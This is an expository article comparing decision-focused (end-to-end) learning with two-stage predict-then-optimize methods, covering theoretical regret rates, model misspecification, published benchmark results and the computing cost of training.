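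The formal condition defines Δ(x) as the gap in true average cost between the best plan and the cheapest corner that isn't optimal, when the features are x. It requires that

probability that 0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ is at most (γδ/B)^α, for every δ > 0

where B is a bound on the size of the decisions and γ is a constant. Suppose the driver's expected time through town varies evenly between 20 and 45 minutes from day to day, and the ring road takes 30. The two roads are within one minute of each other on 8% of days and within half a minute on 4%. Halving the gap halves the number of near ties, so α = 1. The trader's example also has α = 1, and so do many problems whose average costs are linear in the features. If the expected times never came within five minutes of each other, the condition would hold for any α, however large.

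For the direct method, the corresponding rate is n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). The table ignores logarithmic factors.

| α | Effect of halving the gap | Two-stage regret | Regret of direct method | Data needed to cut regret tenfold (two-stage, direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near ties may stay as common | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times, 100 times |
| 1 | Half as many near ties | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 10 times, 32 times |
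| 2 | A quarter as many | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) | 4.6 times, 22 times |

Hu and colleagues construct cases in which no method can beat the slower rate given only that the best decision rule belongs to a known set, so a better proof would not close this gap. The two-stage method also uses information about what the costs can look like. Its faster rate requires one further condition, that the forecast is accurate at almost every value of the features and not just on average. Linear models and decision trees generally meet this condition.

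Hu and colleagues argue that the faster rates describe practice, because any particular problem has some α above zero. This is reasonable, but a rate shows only how fast a method improves with more data. A route planner who faces near ties between routes every morning may need many records before seeing a difference between the methods.

### When the cost is a curve

These results cover linear objectives, where the forecaster needs to predict only the average costs. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods for smooth nonlinear objectives, where the forecaster must predict a probability distribution. Its two-stage method fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, picking the parameters that make the past records most probable. Its decision-focused method picks the parameters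 whose decisions would have cost the least on those records.

With a well-specified model, the regret of both methods falls as 1/n, so the rates don't distinguish them. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore multiplied the regret by n and derived the distribution it approaches as the data grow. In that limit, the two-stage method is no more likely than the decision-focused method to exceed any given level of regret, so its average regret and its risk of a very bad result are no higher. This also holds with known constraints and with features.

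Near its minimum, the cost rises with the square of the distance from it, so regret is roughly a constant times the squared error in the parameters. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest such errors in large samples. The decision-focused method estimates the same parameters with more variance and therefore has more regret.

Suppose the shop that loses 9 for each unit of shortage and 1 for each unit of surplus has daily demand that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 units. The shop knows the standard deviation but not the average. The best order is the 0.9 quantile of demand, which is 25.6 units above the average.

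The two-stage method orders the average of past demand plus 25.6, and with n past records the variance of this order is 400/n. The decision-focused method can reach any order by adjusting its forecast of the average, so it chooses the order that would have cost least in the past. This order is the 0.9 quantile of the past records, and its variance is about 1,169/n. With 100 records, the average regret is about 0.18 a day for the two-stage method and 0.51 for the decision-focused one, which is nearly three times as much. Both regrets are small compared with the cost of the best order, about 35 a day.

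Elmachtoub and colleagues find that the ranking reverses when the model is misspecified. As data accumulate, each method's regret settles at a fixed level, and the level for decision-focused learning is never higher than the level for the two-stage method. Suppose the shop wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 15. The two-stage method adds only 19.2 to the average, so it orders about 6.4 units too few however many records it has. The decision-focused method forecasts an average that is 6.4 units too high, which offsets the error and leads to the right order.

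The figures below are approximate average regrets per day, calculated from large-sample formulas, when the true standard deviation is 20.

| Method | Standard deviation used | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 20 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Two-stage | 19 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Two-stage | 15 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Two-stage | Estimated from the records | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
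| Decision-focused | Any of these | 0.51 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

Assuming a standard deviation of 19 makes the model wrong, but at 100 records the two-stage method still outperforms end-to-end training, and it continues to do so until about 440 records.

### Models that are slightly wrong

The 2023 analysis can't describe that middle row, because its ranking reverses as soon as the model is misspecified, however slightly. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) criticise this abrupt switch in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They split regret into three parts: one that stays constant as data accumulate, one that shrinks as 1/√n and one that shrinks as 1/n.

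Decision-focused learning is at least as good on the first two parts, whatever the model, which they call its "universal double benefit". The constant part is the permanent regret from the table. The 1/√n part has the same source as Bengio's slope argument from the 1990s. Decision-focused training ends where the cost is flat, so a small error in the parameters hardly matters, whereas maximum likelihood with a wrong model usually ends on a slope. For the shop that assumes 15, each unit added to the order would save about 0.68. With 100 records, the estimated average is typically off by 2 units, which moves the day's regret up or down by about 1.4. These swings average out over many samples, but they make the result of any one sample less predictable.

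If the model is nearly right, the two-stage method can do better on the third part because its variance is smaller. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that it can then also be less likely to produce extremely large regret, apart from error terms that vanish as data accumulate. They consider this advantage minor compared with the double benefit of end-to-end training when the model is misspecified. That is a fair judgement for large samples, but with 100 records and an assumed standard deviation of 19, the third part makes up most of the shop's regret.

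Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, directly compare error from model misspecification with error from noise. Their analysis lets the misspecification shrink as the number of records grows. This is a mathematical device to keep both kinds of error in the comparison, not a claim that more records make the model fit the world better. In an ordinary large-sample analysis, the noise vanishes and only the misspecification remains.

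The two-stage method has the lowest regret if the misspecification shrinks faster than 1/√n, because noise then dominates, and the highest if it shrinks more slowly, because bias does. When noise and bias are of similar size, average regret is the sum of a variance part and a bias part. The two-stage method has the smallest variance part but the largest bias part, so no ranking holds for every problem.

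For the shop that assumes a standard deviation of 19, the two-stage order has a bias of 1.28 units. At 100 records its variance is 4, and adding the squared bias of 1.6 gives a mean squared error of 5.6, compared with 11.7 for the decision-focused order. At 1,000 records the errors are 2.0 and 1.2. As data accumulate, the methods tie at a smaller error in the assumed standard deviation, which is about 2.2 units too low at 100 records and about 0.2 too low at 10,000.

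Lan and colleagues also include sample average approximation, which works directly from past costs without a model. For a shop with one product, this is the same as decision-focused learning. The two differ when several products share a parameter, for example when the model fixes the second product's average sales at twice the first's. Sample average approximation sets each order separately, so it has the least bias and the most variance, and decision-focused learning falls between it and the plain forecast on both. In simulated newsvendor problems with several products, decision-focused learning had the lowest regret of the three when misspecification and noise were of similar size.

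The kind of misspecification matters as well as the amount. Lan and colleagues take a model that assumes a bell curve with a fixed width and tilt the true distribution slightly, so that high values become more likely and low values less. The result is very close to a bell curve shifted to the right. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives roughly that shifted curve, and the remaining bias in the decision is negligible compared with the noise. An error in the width is different, because shifting the curve cannot reproduce it. Whether the model can reproduce an error in this way doesn't depend on the decision problem, so a forecaster can check for it without knowing what the forecast is for.

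### If all models are wrong

Every real model is misspecified, which is why the 2025 papers moved on from the two extreme cases. But misspecification favours decision-focused learning only once there is enough data for the model's error to outweigh the noise. The shop that assumes 19 has a wrong model, yet it would be right to use the two-stage method for more than a year of daily records. The results for well-specified models can therefore still be relevant when data are limited, although advocates of decision-focused learning often dismiss them.

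The argument also assumes that the model is fixed. In the table, a shop that estimates the standard deviation along with the average has a regret of 0.32 at 100 records. This is more than the 0.18 it would have if it knew the true standard deviation, because it must estimate one more number. But the permanent error is gone, and the regret is lower than that of the decision-focused method at every sample size. Real demand may not follow a bell curve, in which case the forecaster would need an even more flexible distribution.

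Hu and colleagues tested this idea on a shortest-path problem with 40 streets and up to 1,000 records, using SPO+ because minimising regret directly was not feasible. Least squares did better when the model contained the right terms, and SPO+ did better with a plain linear model that lacked them. With a flexible kernel model, which bases each forecast on similar past cases, least squares came close to matching the correct model, and SPO+ again had higher regret. Some of that gap may come from the training, because the kernel version of SPO+ was so slow that they switched to an approximate method above 500 records. For a planner, the most important comparison is between the flexible model with least squares and the simple model with SPO+, whose regret levelled off well above zero even though SPO+ suited that model better than least squares did.

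A more flexible forecaster needs more data. For a forecaster that assumes only that average costs vary smoothly, Hu and colleagues prove a regret rate of n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)), where p is the number of features and β measures the smoothness. With five features, β = 2 and α = 1, this is n^(−4/9), so a tenfold cut in regret takes about 180 times as much data, compared with ten times for a correct linear model. A planner with few records and many features may therefore have to use a model that is too simple, and so may a hospital that needs a rule short enough for staff to check, such as a shallow decision tree. Decision-focused learning has a statistical advantage in these cases.

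A good enough model is also easier to find for a linear objective, because only the average costs matter. If the records omit an important cause, the costs look noisier, but a flexible model can still learn their averages given the remaining features. For a nonlinear objective, Hu and colleagues point out that the two-stage method may have to learn the expected cost of every possible decision, in which case training on the decision may be more practical.

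### Where practice departs from the theorems

All these comparisons assume that the planner knows the cost function. The shop must know that a lost sale costs 9, but many shops can only guess this figure. A wrong guess leads to bad orders under either method, and the theorems don't establish which method it harms more.

These theoretical results also assume independent records from an unchanging source. Demand on consecutive days is usually related, so 1,000 days of sales hold less information than 1,000 independent records. Noise therefore matters more, which should favour the two-stage method if its model is good. If customers' habits change over time, old records become misleading, and more of them will not help either method.

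Most of the results apply to large samples, but don't specify how large. In simulations of inventory and investment problems, Elmachtoub and colleagues saw similar trends in smaller samples. The 2025 bounds of Elmachtoub and colleagues hold for any number of records, but one error term is proportional to q^(9/4)/√n for a model with q parameters and n records. With ten parameters and a proportionality constant of one, this term falls below 0.1 only after about three million records. In its basic form, the 2023 comparison also requires the model to have no more parameters than there are decision variables, and a typical neural network has far more.

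The least realistic assumption is that training finds the parameters with the lowest regret, or comes so close that the extra regret is small even compared with 1/n. With a linear objective, most users train on a surrogate loss instead, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover one such loss, SPO+. SPO+ responds to the size of the costs, so it keeps some of the information that regret discards and may learn faster than the direct method in the trader's example. But Hu and colleagues expect least squares to do better where SPO+'s consistency guarantee applies. A user who chooses SPO+ because the model is too simple is therefore relying on experiments.

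## How large are the gains on benchmark problems?

Decision-focused learning does better than the two-stage method on most published benchmarks, but the gains vary widely. Some are a fraction of a percent of the total cost, while others cut regret to a quarter of the two-stage method's. On a few problems the two-stage method does better. The size of the gain depends largely on how well the forecaster suits the data, and many benchmarks deliberately use a poorly suited one.

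Most of these tests measure relative regret, which is regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost. If a driver's trips take 105 minutes in total and the best routes in hindsight would have taken 100, the relative regret is 5%.

### The shortest-path test

The best-known benchmark comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas. A traveller crosses a grid of five by five junctions from the north-west corner to the south-east, moving only south or east. The grid has 40 stretches of road, and the cost of each depends on five features. To generate the data, a program picks a random subset of the features for each stretch, adds up their values and divides by √5 to get a number u. The cost is then

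cost = ((u + 3)^degree + 1) × noise

where the noise is either absent or a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The forecaster is always linear, so it is well-specified at degree 1 and increasingly misspecified at higher degrees. At degree 8, raising u from −1 to 1 multiplies the cost by about 255.

Elmachtoub and Grigas trained models on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 records, repeated each setting with 50 different random relationships, and tested every model on 10,000 new trips. Mandi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,000 records, noise and more training methods.

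| Degree | Cost at u = −1, 0 and 1, without noise | Elmachtoub and Grigas | Mandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | About level, least squares slightly ahead with noise | Least squares best, SPO+ slightly behind |
| 2 | 5, 10, 17 | About level, least squares slightly ahead with noise | Least squares and SPO+ best |
| 4 | 17, 82, 257 | SPO+ generally ahead | Implicit maximum likelihood best, SPO+ close |
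| 6 | 65, 730, 4,097 | SPO+ generally ahead | Perturbed Fenchel–Young best, SPO+ close |
| 8 | 257, 6,562, 65,537 | SPO+ generally ahead | Perturbed Fenchel–Young best |

The gap opens between degrees 2 and 4 and then widens. This agrees with the theory of misspecification, but some of the gap arises simply because a few stretches have enormous costs at high degrees, and squaring the errors makes those stretches dominate the fit. Elmachtoub and Grigas anticipated this and also trained a linear model on absolute error. With 1,000 records and a degree of 6 or 8, that model did better than least squares, although it still ignored the decision. SPO+ did better than both.

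They also included a random forest, which can fit nonlinear relationships. It was usually the worst method with 100 or 1,000 records, but did about as well as SPO+ with 5,000. They write in their introduction that the linear SPO+ model "dominates" the forest even when the true relationship is highly nonlinear, which is true for 1,000 records but not for 5,000.

*An evaluation framework for integrated learning and optimization* (Jiang, Tian and Wang, 2026) tests the case where the model is well-specified by simulating a company that chooses between two production plans each month. Plan A costs 100 per unit. The cost of plan B varies around the sum of two raw material prices, which average 40 and 60, so a linear model can represent plan B's average cost exactly. The table shows regret averaged over seven training sizes, from 10 to 1,000 records.

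| Forecaster | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.301 | 1.360 |
| Lasso (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) | 1.380 | 1.410 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.478 | 1.474 |

With linear regression, the two-stage method did better at every training size, and its average regret was 4.34% lower. With the lasso, its average regret was 2.13% lower. These percentages understate the difference because most of the regret was unavoidable. Under the simulated distributions, even a perfect forecast of the average cost would leave a regret of about 1.16.

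The decision-focused training here was crude. For linear regression, Jiang and colleagues multiplied each of the three least-squares coefficients by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, which gave 343 candidate models, and kept the one with the lowest regret on the training records. The least-squares model was one of the candidates, so any replacement had to have regret at least as low on those records. The replacements did worse than least squares on new data, which shows overfitting to regret, though a proper run of SPO+ might have done better.

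The comparison only illustrates the paper's main subject, a checklist for judging how hard decision-focused training will be. The checklist defines hyperparameters as the settings that control a model's complexity, and parameters as everything else. The next step is to check whether there are few enough possible values of each to try them all. Nearest neighbours passes because the only choice is the number of neighbours. A linear model fails because its coefficients can take infinitely many values, so the user has to use an approximate search.

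### Eleven methods on seven problems

By 2023 there were many ways to train on decisions, but their inventors had mostly tested them on different data. Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods on the same problems. One was ordinary accuracy training, and six others appeared earlier: SPO+, the black-box method, implicit maximum likelihood, the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss, and smoothing with a quadratic or a logarithmic penalty. The last four use stored plans. Three ranking losses (listwise, pairwise and pairwise-difference) train the forecaster to rank the plans correctly, and a contrastive loss trains it only to separate the best plan from the rest.

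For each method, they tried a grid of settings, chose the combination with the lowest regret on separate validation data, and ran it ten times from different starting points.

| Problem | Forecaster | How decision-focused methods compared with accuracy training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a grid | Linear | Behind at degree 1, mostly ahead at degree 8 |
| Investment portfolio | Linear | SPO+ slightly ahead except at degree 1; four methods clearly behind |
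| Routes across maps from the game Warcraft II | Convolutional network | All tested methods far ahead |
| Scheduling machines around electricity prices | Linear | SPO+ and several others ahead; listwise and pairwise ranking behind |
| Knapsack (choosing items of unknown value) | Linear | SPO+, black-box and smoothing ahead; ranking losses poor at larger capacities |
| Matching papers that cite each other | Neural network | Most methods about level, except under strict diversity rules |
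| Choosing a subset | Linear | No comparison, since the data contain decisions but no costs |

No method had the lowest regret on every problem. The black-box method had the lowest regret on the knapsack with larger capacities, but was worse than accuracy training on the portfolio problem. Quadratic smoothing did very well at matching and badly at scheduling. Mandi and colleagues attribute the scheduling result to the whole-number requirement, which smoothing drops during training. Without it, the scheduling problem has quite different solutions. SPO+ was rarely the best but never far behind, which makes it a sensible default for a linear objective.

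A method that does well on routes can do worse than squared error on the portfolio problem. The portfolio problem has a limit on risk, which gives its allowed region a curved boundary, and the four methods that fell behind were designed for linear constraints.

Five of the seven forecasting models are linear. Mandi and colleagues say that a network with more layers would forecast the shortest-path costs more accurately, but that they kept the model simple to test the methods with imperfect forecasts. That is a fair way to compare training methods. But a company would normally try the better network first, and it can't learn from these results how much decision-focused training would add after that.

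### Regret with a small neural network

*There is No Silver Bullet* (Geng, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer, because its forecaster is a neural network with two layers of 32 units. It compares the two-stage method with ten decision-focused ones. The figures are percentages of the best possible value, except for the portfolio, where they are plain regret.

| Problem | Two-stage | SPO+ | Best decision-focused method |
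|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, synthetic data | 6.60 | 6.22 | 6.03 (listwise ranking) |
| Knapsack, real electricity prices | 8.75 | 8.41 | 8.08 (listwise ranking) |
| Scheduling, real electricity prices | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 (SPO+) |
| Advertising budget across websites | 20.33 | 5.56 | 5.56 (SPO+) |
| Choosing the largest values ("cubic top-k") | 0.11 | 160.41 | 0.17 (learned loss) |
| Matching papers | 92.96 | 93.33 | 91.04 (pointwise ranking) |
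| Portfolio | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.160 (learned loss) |

The "learned loss" fits a function that imitates decision quality and then trains the forecaster on that function.

A decision-focused method has the lowest regret on six of these seven problems. Geng and colleagues add an eighth, described below, and conclude that integrated training is better on seven of the eight. But the last column shows the best of up to ten methods, chosen after seeing the test results, while the two-stage method gets one attempt. A user has to choose a method beforehand. Regret was lower than with the two-stage method in only 29 of the 67 pairings of a decision-focused method with a problem. Nine of those 29 are on the matching problem, where every method lost more than 91% of the possible value and the test set had just six graphs. SPO+ beat the two-stage method on four of the seven problems, listwise ranking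 beat it on five, and the black-box method beat it on one.

In the scheduling problem, SPO+ cuts regret by 16%, from 1.79% to 1.51%, but this lowers the energy bill by only about 0.3%, from 101.79% to 101.51% of the lowest possible bill. A large factory might well want that saving. The gain is much larger in the budget problem, where the two-stage plan loses a fifth of the achievable value and SPO+ recovers most of that loss.

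Cubic top-k is the problem where accuracy training clearly wins, probably because a two-layer network can follow a cubic curve closely, so the forecasts left almost nothing to improve. The SPO+ figure of 160% means the chosen items had a negative total value. Another method had the same score to three decimal places, which suggests both training runs collapsed to the same useless ranking. Judging SPO+ by that number would be unfair, but a user could run into the same failure.

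The portfolio result also suggests that a correct gradient doesn't guarantee a good forecaster. The objective is smooth, so software can differentiate through the optimiser exactly. Geng and colleagues included a method that does this, but its regret was 0.309, compared with 0.243 for the two-stage method.

Geng and colleagues' eighth problem uses industry data from a financial app. The task is to choose which combination of notifications, text messages and calls to send each user within a budget. Uplift, an offline estimate of the extra responses that the advertising produces, was 0.069 for the two-stage method and 0.135 for the best decision-focused one, a variant of the black-box method. Most of the other methods could not run because they need the true response rates for every combination, which nobody has. The gain is large, but the test set contained only six allocation problems and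 the app's users never received the new plans.

Geng and colleagues also trained models for accuracy for 150 passes and then on decisions for another 150. This improved the black-box method on four of the seven problems and its variant on five. The poor results of these methods may therefore be partly due to starting from random parameters.

### Larger networks and real trading data

Wen, Abeel and de Weerdt (2025), in *Performance and interaction assessment of neural network architectures and bivariate smart predict-then-optimize*, addressed the complaint about weak forecasters. They trained networks of many depths, some with recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step, or attention layers, which weigh features against each other.

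Wen and colleagues' main test concerns a wind farm that must decide how much of its future production to sell in advance at a known price. It sells the rest later at the market price. One network forecasts that price and another forecasts production. The farm pays a penalty if it promises too much, and pays for the waste if it produces more than it can sell. Wen and colleagues used every tenth hour of data from 2015 to 2018, with 143 features. A second test has the same structure but concerns a tomato grower and has only 369 records.

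In the wind case, more complex networks forecast slightly more accurately, which reduced regret only modestly. Training on regret instead of accuracy reduced regret by more, and it did so for every type of network, including the more complex ones.

But training both networks purely on regret was often not the best choice. Simple networks did much better on the training data than on new data, and very deep ones seemed to get stuck in poor solutions. Regret correlated with errors in the production forecast (0.61) but not with errors in the price forecast (−0.01). This makes sense because production limits how much the farm can deliver, so a biased production forecast leads to promises the farm can't keep. The price mostly determines where to sell, and a biased price forecast can still identify the right market.

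Wen and colleagues used the remedy that Geng and colleagues had tried, training first for accuracy and then on regret. They continued the accuracy phase until the error stopped falling, and found this more reliable than a fixed six passes. It lowered regret on new data and cut the average training time from 1.23 to 0.79 hours. After both phases, the networks had nearly the same internal weights as the accuracy-trained ones and differed mainly in constant terms that shift the output up or down.

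That detail may help explain why the gap persisted. The farm's problem resembles the newsvendor's, so the average is the wrong number to forecast however large the network is, and shifting the forecast up or down is roughly the right correction. Wen and colleagues tested a simple version of this correction by weighting the squared errors by the two penalty costs. It avoided some of the worst losses but earned less than decision-focused training. They did not test a two-stage method that forecasts a full distribution, which would have been a stronger baseline.

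### Training a model of the whole distribution

*Diffusion-DFL* (2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, combines decision-focused training with a forecast of the full distribution of outcomes. Its forecaster is a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to produce one plausible outcome, such as tomorrow's demand for each product. Repeating this gives a sample of possible outcomes, and the optimiser picks the decision with the lowest average cost across them.

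The motivation is the same as in the booking example, where a single forecast never led to choosing the tent. In the paper's example, a single forecast pushes the decision to one end of the allowed range, although a decision between the two ends has the lowest average cost.

Training such a model on decisions is awkward because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and there can be a thousand. The paper's shortcut is to draw complete outcomes from the model, weight each by how it affects the decision and its true cost, and adjust the model to make helpful outcomes more likely. This needs only a few denoising steps at a time, and it reduced the memory required from 60.75 to 0.13 gigabytes. Zihao Zhao, who led the project, told Georgia Tech that decision quality hardly suffered.

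*Diffusion-DFL* reports better decisions than all the baselines in each of its tests, which covered factory production, electricity scheduling and share portfolios, with larger gains on larger problems. The most informative comparison for choosing between training methods is with an identical diffusion model trained only to match the data, because a gain over a single-number forecaster may come from modelling the uncertainty, which a two-stage method can also do.

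### What happens when the two-stage model is strong?

With a linear objective, a better forecaster usually narrows the gap between the two approaches. The random forest matched SPO+ once it had 5,000 records. When Hu, Kallus and Mao used a flexible kernel model, least squares had lower regret than SPO+. In Geng and colleagues' tests with real electricity prices and a small network, the best decision-focused method gained 0.66 percentage points on the knapsack and 0.29 on scheduling.

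The shortest-path test probably exaggerates the gap at high degrees, because none of the baselines in its two versions forecast the logarithm of the costs. An analyst who saw costs ranging from 257 to 65,537 would try this standard transformation, since the logarithm is much closer to linear in u. The resulting forecasts might all be too low or too high by a similar factor, but multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the best route.

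On the Warcraft maps, by contrast, accuracy training did far worse than every decision-focused method, even though the forecaster was a convolutional network that can recognise terrain, which largely determines the cost. The regret from accuracy training also grew with the size of the map. Mandi and colleagues explain that a longer route offers more places where an error of the same size can change the decision. So even when a forecaster is flexible enough in principle to predict costs accurately, a large gap between the two approaches can remain after a realistic amount of training.

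Results on real data are also inconclusive. Mandi and colleagues describe an earlier study of delivery routes in which Mandi and others found no advantage for decision-focused training and attributed this to the small dataset, which had fewer than 200 examples. Jiang and colleagues cite a comparison on real data by Vanderschueren and others, in which the two-stage method was generally more effective for classification where some mistakes are worse than others.

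The two-stage baselines in the older benchmarks also got some help from regret on validation data. Elmachtoub and Grigas used it to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients in the smaller datasets, Mandi and colleagues to choose the training settings, and Geng and colleagues to decide when to stop training. Each forecaster was still trained for accuracy, but the final version was chosen by the decisions it led to. A planner can do the same with little extra computation, since it takes one run of the optimiser per validation record for each version and no gradient through the optimiser. A planner whose current forecaster was chosen on accuracy alone could try this before changing the training loss.

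## How much computing does end-to-end training need?

Accuracy training makes no solver calls, while decision-focused training usually makes at least one for every example on every pass through the data. Suppose a company has 10,000 past examples, trains for 50 passes and uses a solver that takes 0.1 seconds per call. Training then needs 500,000 calls, which take about 14 hours on one processor core. Newer methods can cut this to minutes, and a few don't use a solver during training at all. Most of these methods lead to somewhat worse decisions or work only for certain kinds of problem.

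### Where the time goes

The 14 hours apply to a method like SPO+, which calls the optimiser once per example in each pass. SPO+ also needs the best decision in hindsight for each example, which takes another 10,000 calls, or 17 minutes, before training starts. The black-box method calls the optimiser twice per example and would take 28 hours. A perturbation method with ten random draws would take almost six days. Methods that differentiate through the optimiser must also compute the gradient, which often takes longer than solving the problem, according to *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025).

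Companies rarely train a model only once. Trying 20 combinations of settings would take nearly 12 days on one core. But the calls for different examples don't depend on each other, so 32 cores could in principle finish a single run in about 26 minutes.

Training time depends mostly on how long each solver call takes, which varies widely. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) reports timings for several methods on the standard five-by-five shortest-path grid, with 1,600 examples and 100 passes through the data. At degree 8, accuracy training took 11 seconds, SPO+ took 17 minutes and the black-box method took 33 minutes. SPO+ made 160,000 calls, so each took about 6.5 milliseconds. The black-box method took nearly twice as long as SPO+ because it makes twice as many calls.

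A harder problem is to find the cheapest round trip through a set of stops when the cost from A to B can differ from the cost from B to A. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) trained with SPO+ on 1,000 examples of this problem. In the more nonlinear of their two settings, training took 9 minutes with 50 stops, 83 minutes with 100 and about 13 hours with 200, compared with 1.4 seconds for least squares with 200 stops.

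### Making fewer or easier calls

The simplest way to reduce computing is to start from a model trained for accuracy. If the company spends 40 of its 50 passes on accuracy and only the last ten on decisions, it needs 100,000 calls, or under three hours. This has little downside, and Wen and colleagues found it also lowered regret on new data. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues started all their decision-focused models this way, partly because such models are harder to train from scratch.

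If decisions must be whole numbers, the company can drop that requirement during training. The solver then handles a linear program, which it can usually solve much faster, and starting from an earlier solution can save more time. But the relaxed problem can have quite different solutions from the original, as in the scheduling benchmark, and training still needs a solver call for every example.

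Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition*, keep decisions as whole numbers and separate the constraints instead. Their main test is a knapsack with ten limits, such as weight and volume. The method makes ten copies of the decision, each subject to only one limit, and adds a penalty to the objective wherever the copies disagree. It calculates the penalty rates from the true item values before training and keeps them fixed. Each training step can then solve a knapsack with a single limit, which is much easier.

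With 200 items, the simplest version of this method combined with SPO+ had a regret of 2.56%, compared with 2.98% for ordinary SPO+, and reached its best model in 42 seconds instead of 4,350. The 42 seconds apparently exclude the time taken to prepare the penalty rates, which was 4,218 seconds for all ten limits on one core and 462 seconds with ten parallel workers. The simplest version needs the rates for only one of the ten splits. On a portfolio problem with 200 assets, however, the same combination did much worse than ordinary SPO+, with a regret of 14.8% compared with 2.1%.

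The program can also store past solutions and reuse them. Instead of calling the solver, it works out the forecast cost of every stored plan, using one short multiplication per plan, and picks the cheapest. The ranking and contrastive losses described earlier use such a pool. If the solver runs for only 5% of examples and adds its answers to the pool, the company needs 25,000 solver calls, which take 42 minutes.

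The weakness is that the pool may not contain the plan the solver would choose for the current forecast. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) tested a contrastive loss with the 5% rule on a knapsack problem with 300 items and three limits. It trained about 19 times faster than SPO+, but its regret was 15.9%, worse than the 10.3% from accuracy training. On randomly generated linear programs, it was fast and also much better than accuracy training. Because the results differ between problems, it is worth testing the method on a small version of the problem first.

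### Learning the loss or the solver

Locally optimised decision losses (LODL), which Shah, Wang and others introduced in 2022, move the solver calls to a separate stage before training. For each past example, the program samples many forecasts near the true costs, runs the solver on each and records the regret. It then fits a simple smooth function to these results, and the forecaster trains on that function without calling the solver again.

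With 50 samples per example, this preparation takes 500,000 calls, as many as the original training run. It saves time only if the company reuses the fitted functions, for example to try several forecasters or settings. The samples must also cover the forecasts that the model will make. On the wet Monday, if all the sampled forecasts were within 5 minutes of the town road's true time of 40 minutes, they would all lead to the ring road and have zero regret. The fitted function would be flat, so training on it couldn't correct a forecast of 26 minutes.

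The successor to LODL, efficient global losses (EGL), addresses both problems. It fits one function for all examples, using their features, so each example needs fewer samples. It also samples from partly trained forecasters, which are more likely to make mistakes like the 26-minute forecast. Zheng and colleagues describe a related method, LANCER, that alternates between fitting the loss and updating the forecaster, so the samples reflect the forecaster's current predictions. All three methods still depend on how well a fitted function approximates regret.

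Zheng and colleagues replace the solver with a neural network that takes in the travel costs and gives every possible leg of the trip a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "use this leg". They train it on past costs to keep the total cost low, with penalties for breaking rules such as visiting each stop exactly once, so training needs no solved examples. They then freeze the network and train the forecaster by ordinary backpropagation through it, which works because the network's output changes smoothly with the forecast.

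For 200 stops in the more nonlinear setting, both stages together took less than two minutes. With an ordinary solver choosing the final routes, the forecaster had a regret of 14.1%, compared with 25.7% for SPO+ and 178% for least squares. The 178% is a poor guide to how well a good two-stage method would do, because the forecaster was linear and the costs were highly nonlinear. Each result also comes from a single training run.

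Zheng and colleagues also tried the learned solver inside SPO+, which cut training from about 13 hours to 8 minutes but raised regret from 25.7% to 35.2%. A learned solver is also specific to one type of problem. For their second problem, collecting as much reward as possible within a travel budget, they had to design new penalties and a new way to turn the network's output into a route.

### Comparing the best plan with its neighbours

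In a linear program, a corner of the allowed region is optimal if none of the neighbouring corners is cheaper. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, relies on this fact to know when to stop. Berden and colleagues use it to train without a solver. Their loss, LAVA, checks whether the best plan in hindsight, w\*(c), looks cheaper than each of its neighbours under the forecast:

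LAVA = sum over neighbours wₖ of max(ĉᵀw\*(c) − ĉᵀwₖ, −ε)

The margin ε is small, 0.1 in the experiments. Once the best plan's predicted cost is at least ε below a neighbour's, that neighbour no longer affects training.

The driver's best plan on the wet Monday was the ring road, and its only neighbour is the town road. With a forecast of (30, 26), the loss is 30 − 26 = 4, so training lowers the ring road's forecast and raises the town road's until the town road is forecast to be at least 0.1 minutes slower. In larger problems, a corner has more neighbours, but still far fewer than the total number of corners. In the random linear programs that Berden and colleagues generated, with 150 variables and 50 constraints, each corner has 100 neighbours.

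Before training, the program still needs the best plan for each example. Unless the records already contain these plans, finding them takes 10,000 calls, or 17 minutes, in the company's case. The program then finds the neighbours by swapping variables in and out of the solution, as the simplex method does. LAVA's times include finding the neighbours but not the best plans, which Berden and colleagues treat as part of the data. The table shows regret as a percentage of the cost of the decisions taken.

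| Method | Random linear programs | Knapsack, 300 items | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training | 13.6%, under 0.1 s | 10.3%, under 0.1 s | 14.4%, under 0.1 s |
| SPO+ | 1.5%, 180 s | 8.2%, 303 s | 5.2%, 19 s |
| CaVE | 1.7%, 469 s | 11.1%, 174 s | 8.0%, 3 s |
| LAVA | 1.6%, 6 s | 8.6%, 10 s | 6.0%, 13 s |

CaVE, by Tang and Khalil, is an earlier attempt to save time. It solves a small quadratic program to measure the angle between the forecast and the cone of costs for which the best plan in hindsight is optimal.

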